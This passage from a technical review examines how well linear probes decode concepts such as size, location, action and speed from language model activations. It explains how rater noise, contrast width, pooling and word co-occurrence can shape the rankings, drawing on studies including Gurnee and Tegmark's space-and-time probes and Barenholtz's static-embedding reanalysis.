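*How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests size most directly. It takes its labels from the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated 5,553 English words on several scales, including size, from 1 to 7. Words rated above 5 counted as big and words below 3 as small. The scale also covers abstract words, so "love" counts as big and "hush" as small.

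The test used 256 concrete words and 128 abstract ones, with half of each set referring to something big and half to something small. The researchers matched the two halves for length and roughly for frequency, so that a probe couldn't easily use either to tell them apart. They prompted each model with one word at a time and fitted a logistic regression probe to the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) at the last token. They trained the probes on 70% of the words and tested them on the other 30%.

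Concrete words decoded better than abstract ones in all seven text-only models, which had 6 to 34 billion parameters. AUC was 0.76 to 0.85 for concrete words and 0.66 to 0.72 for abstract ones, where guessing gives 0.5. However, the concrete probes had about 179 training words and the abstract probes about 90, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data.

The accuracies look much worse, at 51% to 75% for concrete words, where guessing gives 50%, and in some models they don't match the AUC. If the probe's scores for big and small words form two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%. Qwen-7B-Chat comes close to this, with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 75%, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an AUC of 0.85 and an accuracy of only 59%. Either the thresholds were badly placed or the two metrics were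 aggregated differently across attention heads.

Yao and colleagues interpret accuracies near or below 50% as a sign that Mistral-7B has difficulty grasping size. But its AUC on concrete words is 0.76, which means its activations rank words for big things above words for small things in about three out of four pairs.

The paper's main claim, that training on images improves the representation of size, also depends on the measure. Yao and colleagues compared each text-only model with a related model also trained on images. By accuracy, the image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, for both concrete and abstract words. By AUC, it did better in four pairs for concrete words and three for abstract words, about what chance would produce.

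In a separate test, the models had to complete comparisons such as "to roar is like a(n)..." with a big, medium or small object. People chose a big object for 49% of big abstract words and a small object for 41% of small ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so for 33% and 35%, no better than chance, so having a decodable size direction evidently didn't lead it to match things by size. Its AUC for size was the highest of all on concrete words. On abstract words, the kind used in the comparisons, its AUC was lower (0.72) but still well above chance.

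All of these models are well above the limit for a small model. The test also doesn't show how finely a model orders things by size, because it leaves out every word with a mid-range rating.

### Fifty-eight properties and the layers where they peak

Tikhomirova and Wulff's survey is the broadest, covering 58 word properties in 17 categories. Ten of the properties are measures of word frequency, and others include emotional tone, concreteness, the senses, and how quickly people recognise a word. None of the 58 is a rating of size, speed or location. The category closest to action is "motor", which has seven properties. Five measure how much people experience a thing by acting with a particular body part, such as the hand or foot. Of the other two, one measures how easily the body can interact with the thing, and the other concerns sensations inside the body.

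Tikhomirova and Wulff's main result is that words' properties decode better when the words appear in context. They gave the models each word alone, in a fixed question asking what the word means, and in 50 sentences sampled from web text, averaging the activations across the sentences. Adding either kind of context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median R² by 0.106, and every property improved. The 50 sentences consistently gave better results than the fixed question, though they think the difference may be too small to justify the extra computation.

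A gain that large could easily reverse the ranking of two concepts if one concept's words were presented in sentences and the other's alone. The size scores above are also probably lower than they could be, because the words were presented one at a time.

To compare where properties peak, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass over the layers:

centre of mass = Σ λ(ℓ)Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here λ(ℓ) is the layer's depth as a fraction of the whole model, and Δ(ℓ) is how far the layer's selectivity exceeds the lowest selectivity at any layer. Suppose a property's selectivity is 0.3 above its lowest value a quarter of the way through the model, 0.1 above it three quarters of the way through, and at its lowest value everywhere else. The property's centre of mass is (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.375.

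By this measure, frequency and other facts about a word's use peak early, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning peak later. The properties peaked in a similar order across models. With the 50-sentence method, the rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and it was above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture. The order remained similar across models when the researchers dropped the frequency and context-diversity measures, so those measures alone don't produce the similarity.

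In the five decoders (models that read only the preceding text, as GPT-2 does), the best layer for decoding a property was in the last fifth of the network less than 1% of the time. In the five encoders, which also read the text that follows a word, this share was 7% by selectivity but 30% by R². The choice of score can therefore change which layer appears best, even with the same probe and activations.

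The peaks are also fairly flat. For words in context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. A probe at a reasonable middle layer will usually lose little selectivity, although Qwen3-32B had sharper peaks and lost more towards the first and last layers.

The survey is less useful for ranking concepts by how well they decode. Its charts show how far each category's score falls below its own best layer, so a reader can find the layer where motor ratings peak but can't tell whether they score higher or lower than emotional tone. Many of the properties also overlap, since frequent words tend to be familiar and learned young. Only the encoders are small, with 304 to 570 million parameters, while the decoders have 14 to 32 billion.

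In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens also found an ordering by depth, but for types of prompt. Across four instruction-tuned models, prompts about spatial navigation and logical reasoning became decodable at earlier layers than some other categories. This is weak evidence about how models represent location, because the test had only about 13 prompts per category (215 prompts in 16 categories) and a probe could recognise a navigation prompt from its vocabulary alone.

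### A poorly decoded concept

Moral categories decoded poorly in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), which fitted linear regressions to activations to reconstruct people's judgements along ten moral dimensions. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached an R² of 0.26 at its best layer. Care and harm was the easiest moral foundation to decode, at 0.34, and vices were generally easier to decode than virtues.

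These scores are far below the 0.79 that Barenholtz obtained for longitude from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, so a bigger model doesn't make every concept easy to read. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the activations, because the labels differ too. People can look up a city's longitude, but they often disagree about morals, and noisy labels lower the best score that any probe could reach.

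### Earlier tests and the missing speed scores

Researchers extracted several properties from the same words well before they probed transformers. Grand and colleagues used antonym axes to order things by size, intelligence and danger, so one set of animal vectors can give three different orderings. Their median correlation of 0.47 is for all the properties together, not for size alone. They didn't fit the axes to the ratings, so the correlation should be lower than a trained probe's score.

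Psychologists have also built much longer lists of properties, such as the 65 dimensions of meaning that Binder and colleagues (2016) proposed based on research into how the brain represents concepts. The Chinese study chose six broader dimensions partly because the 65 overlap, with some pairs correlating above 0.8. This overlap also makes probe results harder to interpret. If two ratings correlate at 0.8, a probe that predicts one perfectly will get an R² of 0.64 on the other without detecting anything specific to it. Scores for all 65 dimensions would therefore amount to far fewer than 65 independent results.

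VerbPhysics, a dataset of physical comparisons between everyday objects, covers both size and speed, so a researcher could test both concepts on the same pairs of objects. If the order of the objects in each pair were random, guessing would be right half the time for both concepts.

### The scores side by side

The table below uses four measures, so a higher score in one row doesn't necessarily mean better decoding than a lower score in another.

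| Concepts and scores | Measure (guessing) | Model | Items | Source | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude 0.79, latitude 0.76 | R² (0) | Pythia-2.8B | place names | Barenholtz | good within the row |
| Vision 0.88, space 0.87, social 0.85, time 0.81, emotion 0.77, action 0.75 | correlation (0) | Chinese LLaMA2, 1.3 billion | up to 17,940 words | *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* | good within the row: same words, raters and method |
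| Taxonomic 0.63, other perceptual 0.44, functional 0.43, visual 0.42, encyclopedic 0.38 | F1 (depends on how common the property is) | GPT-2, 345 million | 638 concepts | Derby and colleagues | fair within the row: baselines differ |
| Size of concrete words 0.76–0.85, size of abstract words 0.66–0.72 | AUC (0.5) | seven text-only models, 6 to 34 billion | 256 concrete and 128 abstract words | Yao and colleagues | fair within the row: unequal training data |
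| Care and harm 0.34, ten moral dimensions together 0.26 | R² (0) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | records with human moral judgements | *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | poor with longitude, despite the shared measure |
| Speed | no score | none of the models above | none | none | none |

### Which contrasts recur

The best-supported difference is that broad kinds decode better than finer attributes. Taxonomic properties decoded best in GPT-2 and in the older recurrent network, and Derby and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar gap in other models built from word statistics. Saglam and colleagues' results on scientific topics fit this pattern, since the topics that were hard to separate were usually neighbouring fields. Even within one property, *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* found that probes separated the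 extremes easily and finer steps less well.

Location also decodes well from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, whether measured by coordinates or by ratings of how spatial a word is. Neither result shows whether a model represents one object as being above another, and results for one kind of location may not carry over to others.

The claim that actions decode well has the least support of the four. Space decoded better than action in all eight Chinese models, including both sets of static embeddings, and functional properties decoded no better than visual ones in GPT-2. The first result comes from one set of ratings in one language, and the second uses functional properties as a rough proxy for action. Testing whether probes can distinguish particular actions could give quite different results, since that task would be closer to sorting things into kinds, which small models do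 well.

These figures can't establish whether action decodes better than size, because the two tests differed in several ways whose combined effect is unknown. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the best AUC for size, 0.85, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between the probe's score and the big-or-small label, compared with 0.75 for action. But each size probe had about 179 training words and read a single attention head, with one word in the prompt, while the action probe had up to 14,000 training words and used activations averaged over many sentences. The size test, in turn, had the advantages of using larger models and leaving out the difficult middling words.

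## The view that the ranking comes from the test

A sceptic could argue that any ranking of concepts, including the doubtful one between size and action, reflects only differences between the tests. Ratings can be unreliable, one test can use more extreme cases than another, the wording can reveal the answer, and averaging over a long passage can hide the effect of a single important word. Any of these could produce a ranking even if the activations represented every concept equally well.

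### How noisy ratings cap the score

A word's rating is an average over a limited number of people, and another group would give a somewhat different average. Write the rating as

*y* = *t* + *e*

where *t* is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give, and *e* is the error from asking only a few. Reliability is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from *t*:

reliability = Var(*t*) / Var(*y*)

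The error depends on who happened to take part, so nothing in a model's activations can predict it. If a probe predicts *p* for a held-out word, its expected squared error is therefore

E(*y* − *p*)² = E(*t* − *p*)² + Var(*e*)

A perfect probe predicts *t* exactly. That removes the first term but leaves the second, so

highest expected R² = 1 − Var(*e*) / Var(*y*) = Var(*t*) / Var(*y*) = reliability

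The highest correlation a probe can reach on average is the square root of the reliability. It can score higher by chance on a particular set of test words.

In an invented example, a probe reaches an R² of 0.60 for location and 0.48 for size. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.90 for location and 0.64 for size, the probe has reached 0.60 / 0.90 = 67% of the ceiling for location and 0.48 / 0.64 = 75% for size. Relative to the ceiling, size is the better-decoded concept, even though its R² is lower.

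Reliability depends partly on how many people rated each word. If any two people's ratings correlate at *r*, the average of *n* people's ratings has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Machine individuality* (2026) reports about 19 ratings per word for the sensory scales of the Lancaster norms, a large set of English word ratings, and about 33 for one of the Glasgow scales. If *r* is 0.1, reliability is 0.68 with 19 raters and 0.79 with 33. Two concepts that people disagree about equally could therefore have different ceilings just because one research team recruited more raters.

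Few probing studies correct for this, but Grand and colleagues did in their work on static embeddings. Their median correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.61 once they adjusted for the agreement between raters, which had a median of 0.76. In effect, they divided by 0.76, treating it as the highest possible correlation. If 0.76 is instead the reliability of the averaged ratings, that maximum is √0.76 ≈ 0.87, and the corrected median is only about 0.54. Researchers who correct for reliability therefore need to report which kind of agreement they measured.

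The derivation also assumes that disagreement between raters is random. Ciria, Arias-Trejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Conceptual Concreteness from Sensorimotor Information Using Artificial Neural Networks* that disagreement about how concrete a word is had informative structure. If people split over a word because they understand it differently, the average hides a real difference in meaning, and one reliability figure for the whole list won't describe the problem well. Context causes a similar mismatch, because people rate "mouse" on its own, probably with the animal in mind, while the sentence given to the model may be about computers.

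### Extreme and fine contrasts

The range of sizes in a test affects AUC as well as R². Suppose a probe estimates size on a 100-point scale, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the test compares things rated 10 with things rated 90, the two classes are four standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.998. If it compares things rated 45 with things rated 55, the classes are only half a standard deviation apart and the AUC is 0.64, even though the activations, the concept and the probe's precision are the same.

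*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) tested this directly on models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers used human concreteness ratings to build balanced sets of prompts for four comparisons. The first compared the most abstract words with the most concrete, and the others made finer distinctions at the abstract end, in the middle and at the concrete end. Probes separated the extremes with high accuracy even in shallow layers. Among the finer distinctions, accuracy was highest in the middle of the scale, followed by the concrete end and then the abstract end. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then declined.

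Concreteness therefore has at least four decodability scores, depending on which words the researcher compares. But rater noise can't easily explain the order of the finer distinctions. On a bounded scale, a word's average rating can be close to either end only if nearly all raters agree, while an average near the middle can come from a lot of disagreement. If noise were the only problem, words in the middle of the scale should be the hardest to tell apart, at least when all three comparisons span the same distance. The finding was the opposite, so the activations themselves may vary more along the middle of the scale than at the abstract end.

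Yao and colleagues' size test left out the mid-range words. This made the two classes easier to tell apart and limited the effect of noise in the ratings, since a few unusual raters would rarely move a word from one class to the other.

### Wording that gives away the class

A probe can separate two classes without detecting the intended concept if the classes share few words. In a test of actions, sentences about running might contain "race" and "shoes", and sentences about cutting might contain "knife" and "bread". A probe that detected any of these words would score well. If the same test covered speed with sentences like "the van crept past" and "the van sped past", most of these word cues would be missing.

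*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) shows most clearly what such differences can do, although it wasn't designed to. It covers 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and causation, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For nearly every concept, Agarwal trained a logistic regression on about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, and measured AUC by five-fold cross-validation.

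Agarwal produced the counterexamples, which are passages without the concept, in two ways. For ten concepts, Agarwal sampled them separately, in several cases from another source. For academic tone, the examples are abstracts of scientific papers and the counterexamples are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic language, they are summaries of US bills and Yelp reviews. Agarwal intended the separate sources to stop probes from relying on the domain, but in these cases the label can be predicted perfectly from the source alone. For the other seven concepts, the counterexamples are the same passages with the relevant words, such as "because" for causation, removed or replaced.

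All ten concepts with separately sampled counterexamples averaged above 0.70, and planning, depression, code documentation and bureaucratic language averaged 0.94 to 0.96. The five hardest concepts, which were causation (0.39), hedging, contrast and legal formality (0.41), and negation, all had rewritten counterexamples. This is what we would expect if the ranking came from the test. However, the concepts with rewritten counterexamples also tend to depend on a few grammatical words, while the others tend to show throughout a passage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the concept.

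Agarwal describes the scores on the five hard concepts as near chance and concludes that the models' representations limit them. A small neural network scored 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe, which Agarwal attributes to overfitting. Researchers usually take low scores on both linear and nonlinear probes as good evidence that a concept is missing from the representations.

A score of 0.39 is 0.11 below chance, about four times the 95% margin of error that Agarwal gives for a single fold, so the probes were wrong more often than guessing would be. The paired passages are a likely explanation. If the folds ignored the pairing, about 80% of test passages had a near-identical twin in the training data with the opposite label. A probe that partly memorised the twin would then give the test passage the wrong label. A more flexible probe memorises better and would do even worse, as the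 neural network did. Keeping both members of each pair in the same fold would show whether this explanation is right. Until someone does that, the low scores are better evidence of a problem with the test than of a failure by these models to represent causation.

Probes can succeed even on closely matched sentences. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and Pythia. They used the difference of class means as their probe. To stop it from just recognising words, they subtracted from each token's activation the average activation for that token across sentences. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. They also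 ran probes on the token just before the error, where the sentences don't yet differ in grammar, and these stayed within about three points of the shuffled-label probes.

Under these controls, the models still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and a probe trained on one kind of error often worked on others. The result shows that, even in small models, a probe can find a property when the wording contains almost no clues to it, though grammaticality isn't much like size or speed.

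### Averaging over tokens

To probe a whole passage, a researcher has to turn hundreds of activations into one vector, a step called pooling. Two common methods are keeping the last token's activation and averaging all of them, and the choice of method makes some concepts easier to decode than others.

Suppose a passage has 400 tokens and only one word expresses the concept. At that word, the concept shifts the probe's output by three standard deviations of the background noise, which gives an AUC of 0.98. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging over the passage divides the shift by 400 but the noise by only √400 = 20. The shift is then 3/20 = 0.15 standard deviations, and the AUC falls to 0.54.

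By contrast, averaging over tokens makes a concept such as academic tone easier to decode, because it affects every word a little. If each token shifts by 0.15 standard deviations, one token gives an AUC of 0.54, while the average of 400 gives 0.98. A researcher could therefore rank the two concepts in either order by choosing how to pool. The choice matters less in real models, because attention can copy information about one word into the activations of later ones.

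PoolBench compares 19 pooling rules, and one of its concepts, conditionality (words such as "if" and "unless"), seems to show this dilution. In Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.75 when Agarwal averaged the last four tokens, 0.69 for the last eight, 0.59 for the last 16 and 0.42 for the whole passage. Academic tone scored 1.00 with either the last four tokens or the whole passage, so the gap between the two concepts grew from 0.25 to 0.58 with no change to the model, layer or texts. But dilution alone would lower conditionality's AUC only to 0.5. Conditionality is one of the concepts with rewritten counterexamples, and averaging makes the two members of a pair even more alike, so memorised twins may explain the rest of the drop.

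Across all 17 concepts and three models, pooling mattered much less. Using only the last token, which is common, averaged 0.764. The best rule, which averages each quarter of the passage and then averages the four results, averaged 0.780. Averaging every token at once is almost the same calculation but scored 0.770, so gaps of 0.01 between the leading rules are probably not worth much attention. The method of finding the concept's direction made a bigger difference. The difference of class means averaged 0.737, and the weakest of the four methods averaged 0.591.

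### From tidy prompts to natural text

Researchers often write their prompts to a template, which can make a contrast look cleaner than it is. An independent researcher looked for this in Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 dictionary entries. The test compared ten abstract terms, such as "censorship" and "immigration policy", with ten concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". It measured how many dictionary entries the two groups had in common:

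overlap = entries active for both groups / entries active for either group

An overlap of 0 means the two groups activate no entries in common, and 1 means they activate the same ones. With templates written separately for each group ("One of the components of limestone is..."), the overlap was 0.06. Four neutral templates, such as "Tell me about limestone", gave 0.17 to 0.24, and the terms alone gave 0.15. In about 280 Wikipedia sentences, the overlap was 0.33.

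The original templates clearly exaggerated the abstract-concrete contrast. In an earlier test with tidy prompts, the same researcher got an overlap of 0.28 to 0.29 for positive and negative topics and for living and non-living things, and took this to mean that the model separates those contrasts less well. In natural text, the abstract-concrete contrast had a greater overlap than either of them had with tidy prompts. Nobody tested the other two on Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking of the three might not hold there.

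This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and only ten terms in each group. It also measures overlap rather than probe accuracy. A linear probe could separate the groups perfectly using a single entry that was active only for concrete words, even if all the other entries overlapped. Longer and more varied texts also activate more entries of every kind, which can raise the overlap by itself. Finally, the Wikipedia test used the activation at the target word, whereas the earlier test used the activation at the last token of the prompt.

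### Orderings that survive a change of test

If the rankings came only from the test, changing the test should change them. The usual objection to this view is that some orderings hold across models, pooling rules and contexts, though the strength of this evidence depends on what changed between the comparisons.

Agreement between models is the weakest evidence that the ranking doesn't come from the test. Researchers usually give every model the same labels and texts, so a fault in the labels will produce the same ranking each time. Tikhomirova and Wulff found an ordering that ten models shared, but it ranked properties by the layer where they peak rather than by how well they can be decoded.

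Agreement across pooling rules and layers is better evidence, because it rules out those choices as the cause of the ranking. In PoolBench, the pattern of scores across concepts and pooling rules correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 between any two of the layers that Agarwal tested in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, causation scored between 0.38 and 0.50 under every pooling rule. Changing the pooling rule would not have brought its score close to that of academic tone, though rewriting the test passages might.

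Saurez and colleagues found directions that stayed consistent across contexts for eight kinds of semantic classification in four models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-3B. This makes it less likely that the directions came from particular prompts, but it doesn't show that the concepts would rank in the same order in a different test.

The advantage of concrete words is a more persuasive case because it appears in tests with different labels and measures. Yao and colleagues found it when they probed for size. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) found it by measuring how tightly words of the same category cluster in BERT, an encoder trained on text. It used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when words lie much closer to their own group than to any other and near 0 when they lie between groups. At layer 11, the score averaged 0.52 for concrete categories and 0.34 for abstract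 ones. The one exception was a speech model in the same study, where abstract categories scored 0.54 and concrete ones 0.50. In Gemma 3 270M, 57 dictionary entries favoured concrete terms in at least four of the five templates, compared with 18 for abstract terms, although some of these entries tracked incidental features such as the letter "m". No single fault in a test could easily explain all of these results, though abstract words may well be harder to rate and sort into categories in all of these studies.

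Rater noise alone seems unlikely to explain the small LLaMA2's results in the Chinese study of six ratings, where R² was at most 0.76 for space and at most 0.56 for action. To produce that gap, the action ratings would have to be only about three quarters as reliable as the space ratings, for example 0.71 against 0.95. With 30 raters per word, those reliabilities mean that two people's ratings would correlate at 0.39 for space but only 0.07 for action, so people would hardly agree about action at all.

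Noise also can't explain why time and emotion overtook action between Word2Vec and the small LLaMA2, because noise in a rating lowers every model's correlation by the same factor. At least part of the ordering must come from the vectors.

### What to expect for location, action, size and speed

If the ranking comes from the tests, location's lead should shrink when its labels are no more reliable than those for size. Coordinates come from maps and contain almost no rater noise. Adding random error to them until their reliability fell to 0.64 would lower Barenholtz's R² of 0.79 for longitude to about 0.79 × 0.64 = 0.51, even though the activations hadn't changed. Size should also be easier to decode when the labels are measured lengths or masses instead of ratings, provided that the researcher puts the measurements on a sensible scale, such as a logarithmic one that keeps a few very large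 animals from dominating the result.

Particular actions should be easy to tell apart when each has its own vocabulary, and harder when the sentences differ only in the verb. If a researcher removed each token's average activation and a probe could still separate "the chef cut the bread" from "the chef carried the bread" using the activation at a later word, the probe would be detecting more than the verb itself.

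Tests of size have mostly used an easy contrast, so its score should fall when the test includes medium-sized things. Training on more words and using fuller sentences should raise the score, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Careful testing should improve the results for speed the most. Raters have to decide whether a fast snail counts as fast, which probably makes their ratings less reliable. A sentence also often expresses speed through one verb or adverb, and averaging would dilute that signal, so a probe on the activation at or just after "crept" or "sped" should do much better than one on the average of a long passage. If speed still trailed location with equally reliable labels, equally wide contrasts and the best pooling rule for each, the test could not fully explain the ranking.

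## The view that the ranking comes from word associations in text

Even with ideal tests, location might decode better than speed because of how people write. The names of French towns often appear near "Paris" and "euro", and those of Japanese towns near "Tokyo" and "yen", but the words that appear near fast and slow animals don't differ as much. On this view, a concept decodes well if its different values appear near different words. Any model trained on text would show much the same ranking, whether or not it had anything like a map. Static embeddings are the natural test of this view, because they contain only information about which words occur together.

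### How co-occurrence makes a place readable

Suppose a static embedding had only two numbers for each city, one for how often its name appears near French words and one for how often it appears near Japanese words. The longitudes below are real, but the embedding is invented.

| City | French words | Japanese words | Longitude | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 1 | 0 | 4.8° | 1.6° |
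| Nantes | 1 | 0 | −1.6° | 1.6° |
| Osaka | 0 | 1 | 135.5° | 137.6° |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 139.7° | 137.6° |

The best probe gives "French" a weight of 1.6 and "Japanese" a weight of 137.6, which are the average longitudes of the two cities in each country. Its R² is 0.998. But Lyon and Nantes have the same vector, so the probe predicts 1.6° for both and doesn't show which is farther east. It would also predict 1.6° for every other French city.

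Real text contains many more clues. Places in one country share a language, institutions and a currency, and neighbouring places often appear in the same sentence. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which writers mention together because a bridge connects them, even though they are in different countries.

Barenholtz looked for such clues in GloVe by correlating each frequent word's similarity to place names with the places' coordinates, leaving out country names and other geographic terms. Names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "organising", western ones to words such as "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". Some of the correlations reached 0.45. He picked the strongest correlations among nearly 16,000 words, so the examples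 illustrate the idea rather than test it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the mathematics for associations that fade smoothly with distance. Methods such as Word2Vec learn approximately from

association(*i*, *j*) = log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))]

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Suppose the association between two years, or two places, depends only on how far apart they are. The main components of the embedding are then waves along the timeline or across the map. The slowest wave mostly rises from one end of a timeline to the other, so a weighted sum can read an approximate date from it, and the faster waves add detail.

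The faster waves are also weaker. For words on a circle, such as the months, with associations that fade exponentially, the variance of the *n*th wave is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)

where σ measures how far the associations reach. If σ is 1, the second wave has 27% of the first one's variance and the third has 12%. Rough position should therefore be easy to decode from word associations, and exact position much harder.

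Two words can get related vectors without appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned any two months together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Two villages that no writer has mentioned together could get similar vectors in the same way.

### What writers leave out

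Size may have the opposite problem, because writers seldom say that elephants are large when readers already know it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use the term "reporting bias" for this kind of mismatch between the world and its description in text. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". They attribute the bias to people trying to be informative and interesting, so that they tend to mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is yellow.

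A model that learned size from the adjectives next to "elephant" would have few examples to learn from, and baby elephants might be over-represented in them. The same could happen with speed, since people rarely write that a snail is slow unless its slowness matters to the story.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared how strongly models predicted various human actions with how often people perform them. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect agreement, raw counts from web text scored 2.94 and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 3.77, so the model made the distortion worse. The models did better on colour. When the colour word was hidden in sentences from Wikipedia, BERT-large guessed it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% for always choosing the colour most often paired with the noun.

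*The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that the colour test's correct answers came from Wikipedia and so had the same reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked for objects' typical colours instead. The much larger models PaLM and GPT-3 did significantly better than small ones and agreed more closely with people. If object size behaves like colour, reporting bias should matter most in small models.

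However, these tests don't cover size or speed, and they score the words that a model predicts rather than what a probe can decode from its activations. A good language model should give "large" a low probability after "the elephant was" because writers rarely put it there, but its activations could still separate elephants from mice perfectly. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) attributes BERT's trouble with the typical properties of nouns to reporting bias but does not test this explanation. The claim that reporting bias makes size and speed hard to decode is therefore plausible but unproven.

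There is also good reason to doubt this view, because text can reveal an animal's size without stating it. Words like "tusks" and "herd" show what kind of animal it is. Grand and colleagues used antonym axes to recover some information about size from static embeddings. Gordon and Van Durme themselves note that unstated facts can appear as presuppositions, as in "Both my legs hurt".

Liétard and colleagues come closest to comparing location with a kind of size. They fitted linear probes for the coordinates and population of 3,527 cities, and measured how much each probe reduced the error compared with probes trained on shuffled labels. With Word2Vec, the reduction was 63% for population and 50% for coordinates. With GPT-2, it was 45% and 36%. These figures don't show that population is easier to decode, because the population errors are squared and the coordinate errors are distances. Halving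 every distance would reduce the squared error by 75%. But Word2Vec beat GPT-2 on both tasks, so word associations can make at least one quantity linearly decodable. This may not extend to other kinds of size, because reference works routinely give a city's population, while few texts give an elephant's weight.

### The probes for place and time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* makes the best-known case that good decoding reflects more than word associations. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or more coherent representations of the real world. Their data included the coordinates of 39,585 places around the world and the death years of 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama-2 and fitted ridge regressions to predict these values from the residual stream at the name's last token.

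For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the R² was 0.88 for the coordinates and 0.79 for the year of death. With 70 billion parameters, these values rose to 0.91 and 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

The four-city table illustrates an objection they also raised to their own result. If a model had a separate feature for each country, marking whether a place is in it, the probe could weight each feature by that country's coordinates. The map would then come from the probe's training labels, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

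To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time from the probes' training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would give 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the place's country was held out. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map and accept that a hierarchy of features for larger and smaller regions might explain it.

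Soon afterwards, Marcus's *muddles about models* accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because finding something that correlates with space or time doesn't show that a language model has a causal, semantic model of either. That objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much of the correlation simpler associations could produce. Measuring that requires running the same probes on something that has only the associations.

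### The same probes on static embeddings

In a reanalysis first released in March 2026 and later revised, Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's activations with static embeddings but kept Gurnee and Tegmark's names, their split into training and test data, and ridge regression. For a name of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. Across GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, on about 7,000 test names for each. Fixed word associations alone can therefore account for about half the variance in both.

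Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B did clearly better. Some of their lead might come from distinguishing places or people that share a name, since an average of word vectors is the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits an article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it shares links with. The table compares the results on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector.

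| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
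| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come very close to Llama-2 on year of death. Barenholtz acknowledges that they have two advantages. Each vector is already tied to the right place or person, while a transformer has to identify it from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. The comparison does show that fixed associations can produce most of the score once it is known which place or person a name refers to, but these advantages make it an unfair comparison between the two kinds of model.

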